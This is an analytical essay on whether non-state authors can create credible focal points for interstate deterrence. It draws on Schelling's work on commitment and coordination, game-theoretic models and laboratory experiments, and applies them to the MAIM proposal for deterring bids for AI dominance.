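# Can Non-State Authors Create Credible Focal Points for Deterrence Between States?

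## Deterrence, commitment and focal points in Schelling's work

Deterrence means stopping an adversary from acting by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Its modern theory took shape in the two decades after Hiroshima, when American strategists had to explain how a country could protect itself and its allies with weapons it hoped never to fire. Thomas Schelling, an economist who later won a Nobel prize, supplied much of the vocabulary. In his account, governments make the threats, own the forces, and suffer the consequences of backing down.

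A non-state author is a writer or group that publishes a deterrence proposal without authority to carry out its threats. Scholars, scientists and retired officials have all published such proposals. They can write down who should threaten whom, and over what, but the question is whether they can reasonably hope that governments will come to expect one another to follow the arrangement.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published in March 2025 by a safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the head of an AI company, proposed that states deter any rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the project. It called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Only states could carry out the attacks the three had in mind. Yet they held that the standoff needs no long treaty negotiation, only that states together recognise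 the situation they are in. They also held that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of it, knows that the others know, and so on without end. Whether three private citizens can help bring that about depends on two things Schelling wrote about: how a threat becomes believable, and how rivals settle on one arrangement when several would do.

### Where a threat gets its credibility

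A threat or promise is credible to the degree that the other side believes the party making it would carry it out. Schelling begins *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), with threats that are inherently credible. Nobody seemed to doubt that federal troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether American troops would defend France, or American missiles strike Russia for its sake. A threat to fight a ruinous war over another country's territory is hard to believe because the government that made it might prefer not to carry it out when the time came, and its adversary can foresee this.

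A government can remedy this through commitment, a step that makes it more likely to carry out a threat or promise when the time comes. The classic example is an army that burns the bridge behind it, so that the advancing enemy knows it can't retreat even if it wants to. The American garrison in West Berlin worked on the same principle. Its seven thousand soldiers could not hold off the Soviet army, but Schelling wrote that they could die in a manner that would make it impossible for Washington to stop there. Moscow therefore had to decide whether to start a war.

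Other steps stake a government's reputation instead of its soldiers. In 1955 Congress passed a resolution on the defence of Formosa, now Taiwan, and the United States signed a military agreement with the island's government. Schelling read the resolution as a ceremony that created part of the obligation it proclaimed, since afterwards the United States could not abandon the island without an intolerable loss of prestige. He warned that such resolutions would carry less weight if Congress passed one for every small territory. Commitments depend on one another, so giving way in Berlin would have taught Soviet leaders to disbelieve American threats elsewhere. A government can also bind itself through domestic measures. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not an order came, and to treat any order to stop as false. In *The Strategy of Conflict*,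 Schelling (1960) had already noted that negotiators may stir up public opinion until it permits no concession, so that the other side can see they cannot retreat.

All these devices require a government. A research institute has no garrison to lose, no record of threats kept or broken, and no electorate to punish it for retreating. Schelling never argues this point, but the "we" in his chapter is nearly always the United States.

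In Schelling's account, a country can neither make a genuine commitment nor get out of one by words alone. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and it binds no one. A costly signal is an act that a party unwilling to follow through would lose too much by imitating. Few governments, for example, would keep a garrison for years in a city they meant to give up. The effect of a statement still depends heavily on who makes it. A professor's article threatening nuclear retaliation would not change anyone's orders. But on 22 October 1962, at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy declared that the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western hemisphere with full retaliation against the Soviet Union. Schelling thought that merely affirming this policy must have made full-scale war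 after a single explosion somewhat more likely.

Outsiders appear in the chapter mostly as a nuisance. Schelling complained that all kinds of people in Europe and America had openly asked whether the United States would really fight for Western Europe, while hardly anyone asked whether the Soviet Union would fight for China. A decade of Western talk about a single Sino-Soviet bloc had given Moscow a commitment that it would have found hard to build for itself. If the West always treats China as a Soviet California, he wrote, "we tend to make it so." Commentary can evidently raise or lower credibility by changing what each side thinks the other expects. But in the Soviet case this took years of nearly unanimous talk, much of it from officials, about a government that already had the rockets and troops.

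Deterrence also needs a red line, a threshold that a party states in advance and intends to respond to if anyone crosses it. Schelling valued unambiguous lines because, without one, an opponent will advance by steps too small to provoke a reaction. Deterrence needs assurances as well. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the other man believes that he will be safe if he stops. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, Schelling observed that the power to hurt is most successful when its owner holds it in reserve, because the adversary then has something to lose by misbehaving. He distinguished deterrence from what he called compellence, a threat meant to make an adversary do something or stop something already under way. Compellence is harder because the side that threatens has to move first and set a deadline, and an adversary who complies does so visibly.

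### Settling on one outcome without an agreement

Another difficulty in many conflicts is that the parties would all gain from agreeing on something but cannot or will not negotiate. Schelling asked a small group of respondents to imagine that they had to meet someone in New York City, with no place arranged and no way to communicate. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and when they also had to guess the hour, nearly all chose noon. He noted that the sample came from New Haven, Connecticut, which may account for the choice of station.

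A focal point is the one of several possible outcomes on which parties converge because each expects the others to. If two strangers trying to meet in New York without communicating both go to Grand Central, their choices form an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by departing from them alone. Meeting at any of the city's thousands of other street corners would also be an equilibrium. Logic alone cannot tell the strangers which to choose, so they have to rely on precedent, symmetry or a landmark such as a famous clock.

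A conspicuous choice can attract players even when they would gain more from another. In one of Schelling's games, two players won $3 and $2 if both chose heads, $2 and $3 if both chose tails, and nothing if they differed. Sixteen of the 22 players who stood to gain more from heads chose heads, but so did 15 of the 22 who stood to gain more from tails. In another game, two commanders had to draw a boundary on a map without conferring, and any overlap or gap meant a fight. Most drew it along the river, while the fifteen who didn't drew fourteen different lines.

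Schelling applied the idea of focal points to limited war. Neither side used gas in the Second World War, under an agreement that was largely tacit. A rule of "no gas" could hold where "gas on soldiers only" might not, because each side could guess the simpler rule without talks and expect the other to guess it too. In Korea, the thirty-eighth parallel became a natural place for a stalemate, and the distinction between atomic and other weapons limited the means of fighting. A ceiling on the size of atomic bombs would have been far harder to hold without negotiation. Schelling claimed only that his analysis showed where to look for limits, not how likely states were to find them. In a new preface twenty years later, he was thankful that nobody had used an atomic weapon since Nagasaki.

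Some critics hold that focal points mean nothing once the parties can talk, as governments usually can and the strangers in New York could not. The American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) describes an experiment on this by Andrea Isoni, Anders Poulsen, Robert Sugden and Kei Tsutsui. Two players had 90 seconds to divide discs worth money on a screen, and each could see what the other claimed. If both still claimed the same disc at the end, neither earned anything. The rules took no account of a disc's position. In many pairs, both players held out for the most valuable disc until the last moment. But in one lopsided layout, the player on the left earned 10 per cent more on average over 72 matches, with no advantage except the look of the board. With stakes of a few dollars, the layout had a small effect even though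 the players could communicate. For larger stakes, the case for focal points rests on Schelling's own argument that if talks come down to a final choice that each side must make without knowing the other's, the parties are back in the position of the strangers.

### The mediator and the bystander

One of Schelling's puzzles involves an outside mediator. A man loses $16 and another finds it. The owner offers a reward of $2, the finder demands half, and the house orders each to write down a claim without further talk. If the claims add up to more than $16, the house keeps the money. The mediator, who is well known and respected, then suggests $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder, and tells each that he is making the same suggestion to the other. All 15 respondents, eight playing the owner and seven the finder, followed the suggestion.

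The mediator offered no money and could not punish anyone. He named a number and made sure each man knew the other had heard it. If he had told each man the number privately, without mentioning the other conversation, both would have had to wonder whether it was safe to rely on. Schelling reported no comparison group without a mediator, so the puzzle gives no evidence of how many pairs would have found some other split on their own.

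Schelling's simplest example involves even less authority. When traffic has locked at an intersection, a bystander steps into the road and starts directing the cars. He may favour one street over another, but even the drivers he puts last obey him, because going last in a moving queue is better than being first in a jam. Schelling wrote that the bystander's directions have only the power of suggestion, but coordination requires that people accept some common source of suggestion. The caller at a square dance is in the same position, because every dancer may dislike the dance he calls, but nobody can dance anything else while he has the microphone. Later theory reaches a similar conclusion. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, by Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, summarises the result that a mediator with no resources, no power of enforcement and less information than the two opponents can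 still improve the chances of peace.

The bystander can direct traffic because all the drivers want to get out of the jam, and each can see him and see that the others see him. It also helps that no one else is giving directions. When Schelling gave players two incomes and asked them to share a tax bill without conferring, most split it in proportion to income, but most chose equal shares once he added facts about family size and spending habits. A second bystander waving the other way would undermine the first more than those extra facts undermined the proportional split.

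In another of Schelling's examples, a man calls at a house, demands $10 and threatens to stab himself on the porch if the householder refuses. His threat is more likely to work if his eyes are bloodshot. The householder is judging whether the man would really do it, not choosing among arrangements that would suit them both, so a passer-by's advice would not make the threat more believable. Suggestion can settle which arrangement people adopt when all of them would rather have some arrangement than none. Commitment makes a threat believable when the person who issued it would rather not carry it out, and only that person can make the commitment. A doctor who knew the man could testify to his state of mind, which might well persuade the householder, but the doctor would be reporting a resolve that already existed.

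A government stakes its reputation most easily on a red line that both sides recognise, and an outsider may be the one who points it out. Once both governments accept it as the limit, ignoring a violation does the defender more harm than before, which makes its threat somewhat more credible. Schelling similarly argued that Soviet expectations helped bind the United States to defend distant allies. The outsider can only help establish the line, since the government decides whether to back it with troops.

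Hendrycks and colleagues write in their 2025 proposal that states need only recognise their situation. This can be read as treating the threat of sabotage like the threat to defend California, which is so plainly in a state's interest that it needs no commitment. If that is right, the arrangement mainly needs to be named, and an outside author can do that. But when the time came, a government might tolerate a rival's datacenter rather than risk a war by attacking it. The threat of sabotage would then resemble the American promise to defend France, and publishing the proposal would leave the threat about as credible as before.

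### Levels of government response

An outside writer's influence is hard to establish, even in Schelling's case. According to Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*, his ties to the RAND Corporation, which did research for the American military, led to a role advising Assistant Defense Secretary John McNaughton on Vietnam, including the 1965 bombing campaign. He gave up the role in 1970 in protest at the extension of the war into Cambodia, and later claimed that his theories had never directly influenced American Cold War policy. The article presumes that they shaped McNaughton's expectations of the bombing, but concedes that the extent of Schelling's involvement remains unclear. The response Schelling treasured was more modest. John Strachey, a former British defence minister, told him how much the 1960 book had done for his thinking, and the idea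 that had struck Strachey turned out to be the most elementary in it, that the parties to a conflict can have common interests.

Schelling had standing, which is what an audience knows about an author's expertise, offices held, access to officials and interests. Authors with less standing sometimes reach governments through Track II dialogue, talks between unofficial experts from rival states, often with officials informed. In both cases the influence is mostly hidden, so the five-level adoption scale grades what governments visibly do, which is easier to assess. The invented examples below follow one proposal, in which an institute urges states to respond to the deliberate cutting of an undersea data cable by seizing ships of the state responsible.

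| Level | Government response | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ignored | Two years after publication, no minister, ministry or legislature has mentioned the proposal. |
| 2 | Discussed | A parliamentary committee questions the institute's director, and the defence minister calls the plan interesting but premature. |
| 3 | Wording borrowed | A navy strategy paper adopts the institute's phrase "cable sanctuary" and leaves out the seizure of ships. |
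| 4 | Built into an institution or agreement | Two rival states sign an agreement that maps the sanctuaries and opens a hotline for incidents. |
| 5 | Declared or acted on as a threat | A prime minister announces that the navy will seize ships of any state that cuts a cable, and sends frigates to wait near a rival's ports. |

A proposal can reach level 4 through suggestion alone if both states want a map of protected waters and the institute's map is readily available. Level 5 requires a government willing to risk ships or reputation, and even then its announcement may be cheap talk until it deploys the ships. Proposals need not reach the levels in order, since a government can issue the threat without using the phrase or mentioning its author. Reaching a level also does not prove that the proposal influenced the government. A minister who talks about cable sanctuaries may have got the idea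 from his own admirals.

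## What game theory says an outsider's proposal can change

Schelling's bystander succeeds because every driver wants the jam to end, but a passer-by cannot help the man making threats on the porch. Two small games illustrate this difference with invented payoffs, where a larger number means an outcome that a state prefers.

### Two states choosing a red line

Suppose two rival states would both be safer if they observed the same limit on attacking each other's satellites. One possible limit, A, rules out all interference, including jamming. Another, B, rules out only physical destruction. State 1 prefers A and State 2 prefers B. If they follow different limits, one will treat something the other considers permitted as an attack, and neither gains anything.

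| | State 2 chooses A | State 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 chooses A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| State 1 chooses B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

State 1's payoff comes first in each cell. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* describes bargaining in general as a situation in which the parties want different agreements but share an interest in avoiding a damaging failure to agree.

Both states choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each state chooses at random with fixed odds. State 1 is willing to choose at random only if A and B are worth the same to it. If State 2 chooses A with probability q, then A is worth 3q to State 1 and B is worth 2(1 − q), and these are equal when q is 0.4. By the same reasoning, State 1 chooses A with probability 0.6. They both choose A 24 per cent of the time and both choose B equally often, so they match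 48 per cent of the time and each has an expected payoff of 1.2. The mixed equilibrium is a fair picture of two governments that can only guess at each other's choice, though governments don't actually choose red lines at random. Each would do better if both chose the line it likes less, which would give it 2.

Suppose a research institute publishes a proposal for line A. The payoffs stay the same, but if each state expects the other to follow the proposal, State 1 gets 3 and State 2 gets 2. State 2 would get nothing by holding out for B alone. The proposal is therefore self-enforcing, and both states are better off than without it.

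The two states need different amounts of confidence to follow the proposal. State 1 does better with Line A if it thinks State 2 is more than 40 per cent likely to follow. State 2 gives up more by following, so it needs to be more than 60 per cent sure that State 1 will follow. It can reach that level by reasoning about State 1's threshold, and should follow if it is more than 60 per cent sure that State 1's own confidence is above 40 per cent. As with Schelling's mediator, this works only if each state knows that the other has seen the proposal.

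The institute's bias towards State 1 does not make the proposal ineffective, just as drivers obeyed Schelling's bystander even when he favoured the other street. A competing proposal does far more damage. Suppose that an institute in State 2's capital publishes an equally prominent case for line B. Each state might now think there is an even chance that the other will choose A. That is above State 1's threshold for choosing A but below State 2's, so State 1 chooses A and State 2 chooses B. Both get nothing, which is worse than the 1.2 each could expect before anyone published. The same thing happens whenever both states put the chance between 40 and 60 per cent. If they foresee this and go back to guessing, each can again expect only 1.2, so the original proposal no longer helps them. State 2's analysts have a strong incentive to write such a reply, since their government gains a point if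 the states settle on B rather than A.

This assumes that the states cannot talk. *Focal Points in Pre-Game Communication* models players who negotiate before they act, but only over equilibria that have become focal, and explores how this restriction can make the result more efficient. If the two governments do negotiate, rival proposals for A and B may at least give them a short list of options, so an outsider who cannot settle the matter might still determine which options the diplomats discuss.

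### Who gets to arbitrate

The economist Roger Myerson has worked out what a proposer needs to prevail over competitors. His *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009) describes two people who each decide whether to claim a valuable asset near them both. If one claims it and the other defers, the claimant gets all of it. If both claim it, they fight and both lose. A mutual friend tosses a coin and awards the asset to one of them. The loser gets nothing, but she expects the winner to claim the asset, so she does best to defer and avoid a fight, and the friend needs no power to enforce the award.

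The loser would like to ask another friend or flip another coin. If the players recognise someone as a higher authority, that person can reverse the decision. Myerson concludes that this kind of arbitration works only if the players agree on who has jurisdiction and when a judgment is final. He suggests that oracles served societies well partly because no one could appeal to an authority above the gods. When a think tank makes a proposal, however, another can always offer a rival one, and governments have no convention for choosing between them.

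*Arbitration in Anarchy* (2020), which studies how arbitration can work without a state to enforce it, adds that an arbitrator always needs some consent from the parties. They must normally request arbitration and then take part in it, and nobody asked the institute for its view of satellites.

Myerson's earlier paper *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* describes two players who struggle over $20, each paying $1 per minute until one gives up. If nothing marks out either player as the rightful claimant, then in one equilibrium each has a 4.8 per cent chance of giving up in any given minute. The struggle lasts nearly ten minutes on average, and its cost cancels out the players' expected winnings. An outsider whom both would listen to could save them that cost by naming one of them as the rightful claimant.

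A history of hostility makes the outsider's job harder. In another of Myerson's games, two players get 50 each if both are friendly and 20 each if both are aggressive. If only one is friendly, that player gets nothing and the aggressor gets 40. Both friendliness and aggression are equilibria, but being friendly is the better choice only for a player who thinks the chance that the other will be friendly is more than two-thirds. Myerson imagines an island where everyone has come to expect aggression, so an islander who tried being friendly would get 0 instead of 20. He thinks only someone the islanders see as an authority or leader, and who can point to a better equilibrium, can change what they all expect. Governments that have distrusted each other for decades are more like these islanders than like strangers, so a published appeal for mutual restraint has to overcome expectations that both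 sides have good reason to hold.

### Recommendations that depend on chance

An author who always recommends line A always favours State 1. In 1974 Robert Aumann introduced a more flexible kind of recommendation, the correlated equilibrium. An outside device recommends an action to each player, and each does best to follow the recommendation as long as the others follow theirs. *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations* (Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal, 2018) gives the example of a traffic light, which favours one driver or the other at random. The driver who sees red stops because he expects the cross-traffic to keep moving.

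In the red-line game, a public coin toss between A and B would give each state 2.5 on average, more than twice what it would get by guessing. The gain is larger when the prizes are less equal. Anbarcı and colleagues calculate that when the favoured player gets 13 and the other gets 1, players without guidance would match only 13 per cent of the time and earn 0.93 each on average. If they followed a random recommendation, they would average 7 each.

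Unequal prizes also give the loser a motive to disobey. Anbarcı and colleagues model this by letting players resent the amount by which the other does better. The loser will disobey if the weight it puts on that gap exceeds its own payoff divided by the gap. In the red-line game, the gap is 1 and the loser's payoff is 2, so the weight would have to exceed 2. Anbarcı and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that about 90 per cent of people have a weight of 1 or less. In the game with prizes of 13 and 1, a weight above one-twelfth would be enough. Rival governments often judge an agreement by how much the other side gains, and they may well resent the gap more than participants in an experiment do. This suggests that an author should look for a red line that burdens the two sides roughly equally, even if a lopsided one would be an equilibrium in theory.

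An intermediary can do more by advising each state privately. Suppose two states get 6 each if both hold back. If only one presses on, it gets 7 and the other gets 2, and if both press on, they get nothing. Both holding back is not an equilibrium, because either state could gain by pressing on. A trusted intermediary chooses with equal odds among three outcomes: both hold back, only State 1 presses on, or only State 2 does. It then privately tells each state what to do. A state told to hold back knows there is an even chance that the other was told the same, so it expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from pressing on. A state told to press on knows that the other will hold back, so it gains by obeying, getting 7 instead of 6. Each state gets 5 on average, compared with 4.5 from a public coin toss between the two outcomes in which only one presses on.

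No one can use an article to tell each government something different, because both read the same text. But *One Shot Public Mediated Talk* (1997) proves that a mediator can achieve nearly everything possible by telling the players different things privately with a single public announcement, provided that each player has first sent the mediator a private message. Each player can then interpret the announcement using its own message, which the other has not seen. An ordinary author receives no such messages, but the organiser of a Track II dialogue might obtain something similar if the participants know what their governments think and are willing to share it.

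### A threat that its owner would rather drop

The red line on satellites would hold because both states want some line. Now suppose a challenger is deciding whether to race for a decisive weapon, and a defender has threatened to sabotage the project. The challenger moves first, then the defender responds.

| Outcome | Challenger | Unwilling defender | Willing defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
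| Challenger races, defender acquiesces | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Challenger races, defender sabotages | −2 | −3 | −1 |

Because the unwilling defender fears retaliation, it would lose 3 by carrying out its threat of sabotage. Once the race has started, it would lose only 2 by acquiescing, so it acquiesces. The challenger can work this out in advance and races.

Suppose that an institute then publishes a strong case for the threat of sabotage. Both governments read it, and each knows that the other has. The defender still prefers losing 2 to losing 3, and the challenger still knows it, so the threat remains empty. The willing defender loses only 1 by sabotaging, so the challenger expects sabotage and holds back, as it would have without the publication.

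Myerson's earlier paper illustrates this contrast with a game. Players who have never met sit in a circle wearing name tags, and each writes down one name. If they all write the same name, everyone gets $100 and the person named gets $200. Before they start, a stranger walks in, puts a shiny crown on someone's head, and leaves. The players may well all write that person's name. But if each player instead gets $100 every time anyone writes his own name, everyone will write his own name, regardless of the crown. Myerson concludes that anything conspicuous can guide players to an equilibrium but cannot keep them at an outcome that isn't one.

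Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (2008) qualify this in *On the Role of Non-equilibrium Focal Points as Coordination Devices*. They studied coordination games with many equally good equilibria and a conspicuous option that was not an equilibrium and was worse for everyone. They argue, with some experimental support, that this option can still attract players' choices and help them settle on a small group of closely related equilibria. A proposal built around a threat that isn't credible might therefore accidentally help if governments drop the sabotage and settle on something near it, such as notifying each other of large projects. But that requires a nearby arrangement that both sides want, and the sabotage game with an unwilling defender has none, because the challenger gets everything it wants by racing.

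A more serious objection is that the game ends after a single race, whereas states deal with each other for decades. A government may accept a loss now to preserve a reputation that deters others later. Suppose acquiescing would also encourage other rivals, causing the unwilling defender to lose a further 2. It would then lose 4 by acquiescing and 3 by sabotaging, so its threat would be credible. If those rivals instead regarded the weapons race as a special case, the defender would lose only 2 by acquiescing, and its threat would not be credible. Both views are self-consistent, so the threat's credibility depends on which view everyone expects everyone else to take.

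Myerson illustrates this with the Athenian attack on Melos, as Thucydides tells it. Athens had a reputation for subjugating islands in the Aegean, but it was unclear whether this meant all islands or only those that Ionian Greeks had settled. The Melians were Dorians and argued for the narrower reading. The Athenians feared that the other islands would adopt the wider one and revolt if Melos were spared, so they destroyed Melos at considerable expense. The Melians' proposal for what the Athenian threat should mean was coherent, but it failed because the Athenians did not expect the other islands to accept it.

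Myerson concludes from cases like this, crediting Schelling, that a state has to coordinate its deterrent strategy with the adversary it wants to deter. The adversary has to understand the strategy well enough to judge whether the state has kept to it. If the terms are vague, the state will be tempted to deny that they cover the case at hand. An outside author can help by writing down exactly what would count as a violation and making sure that people in the rival capital read it. This clarity makes a threat credible only if the defender's reputation is worth more to it than the extra loss it takes by carrying out the threat. In the sabotage game that extra loss is 1, so a defender that values its reputation at less than 1 will acquiesce, however precisely someone else has defined the violation.

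### Reading a government's resolve from an outsider's article

So far the challenger has known whether the defender is willing to act, but usually it has to guess. If it puts the chance that the defender is willing at b, racing is worth 2(1 − b) − 2b, or 2 − 4b. This is negative only when b is above 50 per cent, so the challenger holds back only if it thinks the defender is more likely than not to act.

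Suppose the challenger initially puts the probability that the government is willing at 30 per cent, or odds of three to seven. New evidence multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the government is willing divided by the probability of seeing it if the government is not. To bring the odds to one to one, the ratio must be 7/3. An article that recommends sabotage therefore changes the challenger's decision only if it was more than 7/3 times as likely to appear under a willing government as under an unwilling one. The quality of its argument matters only if a good argument is itself a sign of official backing.

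Here are three invented cases, all starting from a belief of 30 per cent.

| Who publishes | Chance of publication if willing | Chance if unwilling | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An institute that writes about everything | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 33% |
| Campaigners trying to stir a reluctant government | 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 24% |
| Recent officials writing with ministers' knowledge | 80% | 20% | 4 | 63% |

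The institute would probably have published anyway, so the challenger learns almost nothing from its article. The campaigners' article weakens deterrence because people tend to call for a threat when their government has not made one, and a careful reader in the rival capital will notice this. The officials' article is enough to change the decision because it would probably not have appeared without the ministers' approval. This is one reason Eric Schmidt's access to American officials might matter more to a foreign reader than his arguments do.

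The challenger can also learn from the absence of an article. If a willing government's former officials would publish such an article 80 per cent of the time, and none appears, the challenger's belief falls from 30 to about 10 per cent. An ordinary institute's article can move the challenger's belief past the 50 per cent threshold if it is already close. At 48 per cent, a likelihood ratio of 1.1 is just enough.

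It would take eight independent weak articles, each with the ratio in the table's first row (1.125 before rounding), to move the challenger from 30 per cent past 50. But articles on a fashionable subject are seldom independent, because their authors read one another, attend the same workshops and often share funders. The eighth article may therefore add nothing to what the challenger learned from the first.

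Imitation could also lower the ratio. If an unwilling government noticed that articles by former officials deterred its rivals, it would arrange for some. Its motive would be stronger than a willing government's, because it gains 2 when the challenger holds back, while a willing government gains only 1. If unwilling governments arranged such articles as often as willing ones, the ratio would fall to 1 and nobody would learn anything from them about a government's willingness. The articles therefore remain good evidence only if something stops unwilling governments from arranging them.

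### Costs that only a government can bear

The standard account of what could stop leaders from bluffing is the political scientist James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), which distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can tie their hands by threatening in public, so that domestic audiences will punish them if they fail to follow through. Or they can sink costs by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilising troops. In the equilibria of Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

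Tying hands changes the defender's payoffs directly. Suppose that the unwilling defender's prime minister promises on television to sabotage any such project, and that voters would punish her with a loss of 1.5 if she broke her word. Acquiescing now means a loss of 3.5, while sabotage still means a loss of 3, so the threat has become credible. A punishment of less than 1 would not have made it credible.

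An outside author has no voters but can belong to the audience that punishes a leader for backing down. If journalists and legislators have learned from a proposal to recognise a particular red line, a prime minister who adopts that line and then abandons it will probably be punished more than she would have been for breaking an obscure promise. The author may thus add to the punishment for backing down, but only after the government has chosen to expose itself to it.

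Sinking costs does not always distinguish a willing defender from an unwilling one. If the challenger is going to race, the willing defender ends up at −1 and the unwilling one at −2. The willing defender would therefore pay up to 1 for a military exercise that persuaded the challenger to hold back, while the unwilling one would pay up to 2. The unwilling defender would copy any exercise that was worthwhile for the willing one. An exercise can distinguish them if willing defenders have more to lose. A defender that would lose 4 by acquiescing and 3 by sabotaging would pay up to 3 for an exercise that deterred the challenger. An exercise that cost 2.5 would be worthwhile for this defender but not for the unwilling one, so the challenger could tell them apart.

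An author can also sink costs, for example by paying for research or giving up a well-paid job to campaign. This shows the author's resolve, but the challenger wants to know whether the defender's government is resolved. The author's sacrifice is evidence of that only to the extent that it is more likely when the government is resolved than when it is not.

Real military moves often combine the two kinds of signal. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that a state pays for mobilisation whether or not war follows, but that mobilising also raises its chance of winning if war comes. In the sabotage game, a defender that moved equipment close to the target might cut the cost of sabotage from 3 to 1.5, and would then prefer to carry it out. Slantchev also finds that bluffing becomes possible once a model includes both effects, so an adversary can't treat mobilisation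 as proof of resolve.

Some direct evidence suggests that politicians read such signals as the theory expects. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament and found that both kinds of signal affected their judgements of resolve, as they did the public's. Survey answers may not match how politicians decide in a crisis.

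It is more doubtful that governments send the signals. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that leaders avoid tying their hands because they dread being dragged into the wrong war, and that they make flexible commitments that leave them a way out. He rejects the familiar view that states bound themselves during the Cold War with treaties, tripwire garrisons and public promises. If he is right, governments will dislike any proposal that asks them to promise automatic sabotage, and the version they do adopt will probably contain loopholes. Myerson warns against such loopholes because a government with a vague commitment can deny that it applies. The proposals that governments find easiest to accept may therefore deter least.

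Governments can sometimes convince each other by talk alone. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* discusses a private diplomatic message from Germany to Russia. It staked no reputation at home, carried no explicit penalty, and was so noncommittal that hardly anyone could have accused Germany of bluffing. Most theories of signalling imply that Russia should have learned nothing from it, yet Russia did. This weakens the claim that talk between governments is worthless. It is less help to an outside author, because the message came from the government that would decide what Germany did, and the same words from a professor in Berlin would have shown Russia only what the professor thought.

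### What a biased expert can still tell a minister

An author may also know something that the government doesn't. In the sabotage game, the defender believes that it will lose 2 if the challenger gets its weapon. If a physicist shows the defender's ministers that the true loss is 4, sabotage becomes the better choice because it would lose the defender only 3. The physicist has then made the threat credible, at least to anyone who knows that the ministers were persuaded. This is a third way for an author to matter, besides suggesting a line and testifying to a government's resolve, and it may be the strongest in the sabotage game.

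It depends on ministers believing the physicist, who may have a motive to mislead them. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this problem in 1982 in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In a simple version of their model, the danger is a number between 0 and 1, every value is equally likely, and only the expert knows the number. The minister wants a response equal in strength to the danger, and the expert wants one stronger by 0.1. If the minister believed every report, the expert would add 0.1 to each. The minister would expect this and subtract it, the expert would exaggerate further, and the minister would soon learn nothing from exact reports.

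Coarse reports can still be credible. With a bias of 0.1, the expert can credibly convey at most whether the danger is above or below 0.3. The minister responds to a report that it is below with 0.15, the middle of that range, and to a report that it is above with 0.65. An expert who knows that the danger is exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, halfway between the two, and so has no reason to prefer either report. The expert does better with the milder report when the danger is lower than 0.3 and with the stronger one when it is higher. As the bias grows, the reports become less informative, and at 0.25 or more the minister learns nothing from them. A campaigner whom everyone knows to favour tough measures may convince a government that a danger is more than trivial. When the case for sabotage is marginal, only an expert whose wishes were much closer to the government's could show that the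 danger is great enough to justify it.

Even a biased adviser can be worth following. Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), in *Fool Me Once*, describe a game in which five investors each choose whether to keep 7 units or invest them. Those who invest each receive the number of people who invest plus a quality score from 0 to 5, which only an adviser has any information about. The adviser gains from full investment at every score above zero, although the investors lose by it at a score of 1 and only break even at 2. In what game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, the investors ignore the adviser. In another equilibrium, the adviser recommends investing whenever the score seems to be above zero, and everyone follows. The investors then earn 7.73 on average, compared with 7.5 if they always invest and 7 if they never do, even though the advice sometimes leads to losses.

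If the game is repeated, the investors can do better still, because they can stop listening to an adviser who recommends investments that bring them no gain. An adviser who wants to be heard next time then has a reason to stay quiet when the score is 1 or 2. Similarly, an institute that advises governments for decades can lose its audience by urging a government to make a threat it later regrets. An author who expects to write only one proposal has less to lose.

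## Laboratory tests of advice from people outside the game

In the red-line game, a published proposal works if each state expects the other to follow it. Since the early 1990s, economists have tested whether players expect each other to follow advice from someone outside the game. In the simplest experiments, two students who cannot talk to each other earn money only if their choices match, and they can ignore the advice.

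### Advice from the experimenter

Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio (1992), in *Credible assignments in coordination games*, had pairs of players choose among three options. Both players earned money if they chose the same option, and one option paid more than the others. The experimenters projected an announcement on the laboratory wall and read it aloud. When it named the best-paying option, 98 per cent of pairs matched on it, according to Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, in *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game*, but those players had every reason to choose that option anyway. Naming an option that was worse for both players was a harder test, and Kuang, Weber and Dana (2007), in *How effective is advice from interested parties?*, report that 48 per cent of players followed that announcement too. Brandts and MacLeod (1995), in *Equilibrium selection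 in experimental games with recommended play*, found that 31 per cent followed such a recommendation in a different game.

Kuang and colleagues ran their own version with students at two universities in Pittsburgh. Players who matched each earned 6, 5 or 4 points, depending on the option, and each point was worth 50 cents. All 20 players who received no advice chose the option worth 6. When the experimenter recommended the option worth 5, nine of 18 players chose it.

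These nine did not benefit from their choice. If everyone who ignores the advice chooses the option worth 6, following it is the better choice only for a player who thinks her partner is more than 55 per cent likely to follow. With half the players following, a follower would average 2.5 points against a random partner and a player who ignored the advice would average 3. Without advice, everyone got 6. Advice that only half the players follow can therefore be worse than no advice if they already had an obvious solution. Similarly, an outsider who proposes a new red line could unsettle one that both states already observe.

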